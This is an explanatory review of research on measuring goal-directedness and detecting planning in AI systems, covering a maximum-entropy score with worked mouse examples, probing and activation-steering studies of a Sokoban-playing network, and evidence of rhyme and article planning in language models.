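*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. It is how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random, rather than by using a rival device hypothesis.

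In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row of three cells, with cheese on its left or right. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. We need a prediction of what a cheese-seeking mouse would do, but we don't know how competent it is. So for each average utility the mouse could achieve, we take the most random behavior that achieves it, which adds no further assumptions. For this mouse, the probability of moving toward the cheese is then

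e^β/(e^β + e^(−β))

where β measures how reliably it pursues the cheese. At β = 0 it moves at random, and as β grows it almost always goes the right way. We choose the β that best predicts the real mouse. The score is the average natural logarithm of the probability we gave to its actual moves, minus the same average for random guessing.

Suppose the mouse goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best β is ln 2, or about 0.69, which gives a predicted rate of 80 percent. The average logarithm is 0.8 · ln 0.8 + 0.2 · ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19.

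| Moves toward the cheese | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because β can be negative. MacDermott and his colleagues accept this result because consistent avoidance is also unlikely to be an accident.

Another test of the measure used a windy grid of 4 by 10 cells with a goal in one corner. The score fell toward zero as the behavior became more random. It also fell when the goal was enlarged, because many more ways of behaving then succeed, so success is weaker evidence that the system is aiming for the goal. When a program searched for the goal that best predicted the behavior, the score stayed high, because the system always went to the nearest part of the enlarged goal.

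*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) compares two ways of generating behavior at random, one of which favors goal-directed behavior more. It scores a system by how much more likely the system's observed behavior is under that method than under the other.

Neither measure tests for planning. A thermostat that always heats a cold room and never heats a warm one would get the maximum score of 0.69 per decision on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, if those choices are best for keeping the room near its set point.

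### Is a goal in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. If we remove the cheese from a mouse's grid, every path is equally good for finding it, so a mouse that wants cheese looks the same as one that wanders. If we replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, we again can't infer its goal from its choices.

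These cases are less of a problem than they seem. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is zero for anything a system can't affect, and say a low score is only a lack of evidence. Another remedy, which Rajcic and Søgaard credit to Everitt and colleagues, is to first measure what a system can do and then ask how much of that ability it uses for the goal.

A harder problem is how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheddar may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat, and its path would be the same in each case. Experimenters can narrow this down by changing the food, as Adams and Dickinson did with their two kinds of pellet, but there is always a finer distinction that they haven't tested.

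If we add a second mouse, and each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. We could fix one mouse's behavior and score the other, but the score would then hold only against that opponent.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system alone. MacDermott and colleagues largely concede that the score depends on which variables we choose. For example, any system that never acts at random gets the highest possible score if we count its own actions as its goal. Still, a measurement can depend on a choice without being a matter of opinion. A passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the train or the ground, but everyone who makes the same choice gets the same answer. The comparison is imperfect because physics has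 exact rules for converting between the two speeds, and nobody has such rules for goals.

Looking inside a system doesn't always help. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. Different weights can produce the same behavior, so a goal may not leave a recognizable pattern in them. But the study tested only one method on raw weights. Researchers have had more success with *activations*, the numbers a network computes as it runs.

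### A network that plans its pushes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in world model or search. The network updates its activations three times before each move.

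They looked for signs that the network forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They searched for plans with *linear probes*, formulas that add up activations with different weights. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. It had only 160 adjustable numbers, but it did far better than a similar probe that was given the board instead of the activations.

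The predictions usually form routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board. The routes grow from both ends, and the network sometimes replaces a blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers made the network stand still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate, as we would expect if it was using the time to improve its plan.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the network's activations. They designed levels with a short route and a long one. They added the pattern for "never" on the squares of the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the pattern for the direction that leads along it. They counted the change as a success if the network still solved the level but took the long route. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar size instead. They made 200 levels of each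 type by rotating and reflecting 25 originals.

| Layer changed | Player's route | Random patterns | Box's route | Random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for the player's route are strong evidence that the network acts on these plans. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it comes mostly from individual examples. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a possible mechanism in a similar network. Some of its connections encode how each push changes a box's position, which amounts to part of a world model. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a route and erase its last steps, so another route can replace it.

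Bush and colleagues found similar signs in a simplified version of Pac-Man and in a different kind of network. It is still an open question whether networks in general learn to plan, in any environment.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

Language models write one word or part of a word at a time, but they could still plan ahead. Anthropic tested whether its model Claude 3.5 Haiku does so when writing rhyming couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers had guessed that it wrote word by word without much forethought until it needed a rhyme.

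Researchers found activations for "rabbit" at the line break, before the model began the second line of the poem. When they suppressed these activations, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also inserted activations for "rabbit" or "green" in a sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70 percent of cases. It often changed the rest of the line to suit the new ending.

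This shows that the model can settle on an ending and write toward it. It is weaker evidence of planning than the Sokoban results, because the experiment doesn't show the model predicting how several possible lines would turn out and choosing the best.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that a model plans only if its activations represent a future word and cause the model both to write that word later and to prepare for it. For example, a model that is about to call someone "an accountant" has to write "an" before "accountant". In their tests of Qwen-3 models, the two smallest always chose "a", while the one with 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) got more than 80 percent of the "an" cases right. Suppressing the activations for the planned word made "an" less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely. With couplets, however, even the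 large models rarely prepared for a rhyme far in advance.

Other work from 2026 seems to disagree about how common such planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that adding a suitable pattern of activations changed both the rhymes and the words leading up to them in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in three model families, but found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information there.

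The difference may come from the methods. Adding a pattern shows that a model can respond to a rhyme someone else supplies, but the model could still choose its own rhymes only at the end of the line when left alone. Ma and Rui replaced activations with those from another run, which better tests whether the model normally depends on what it has stored at that point.
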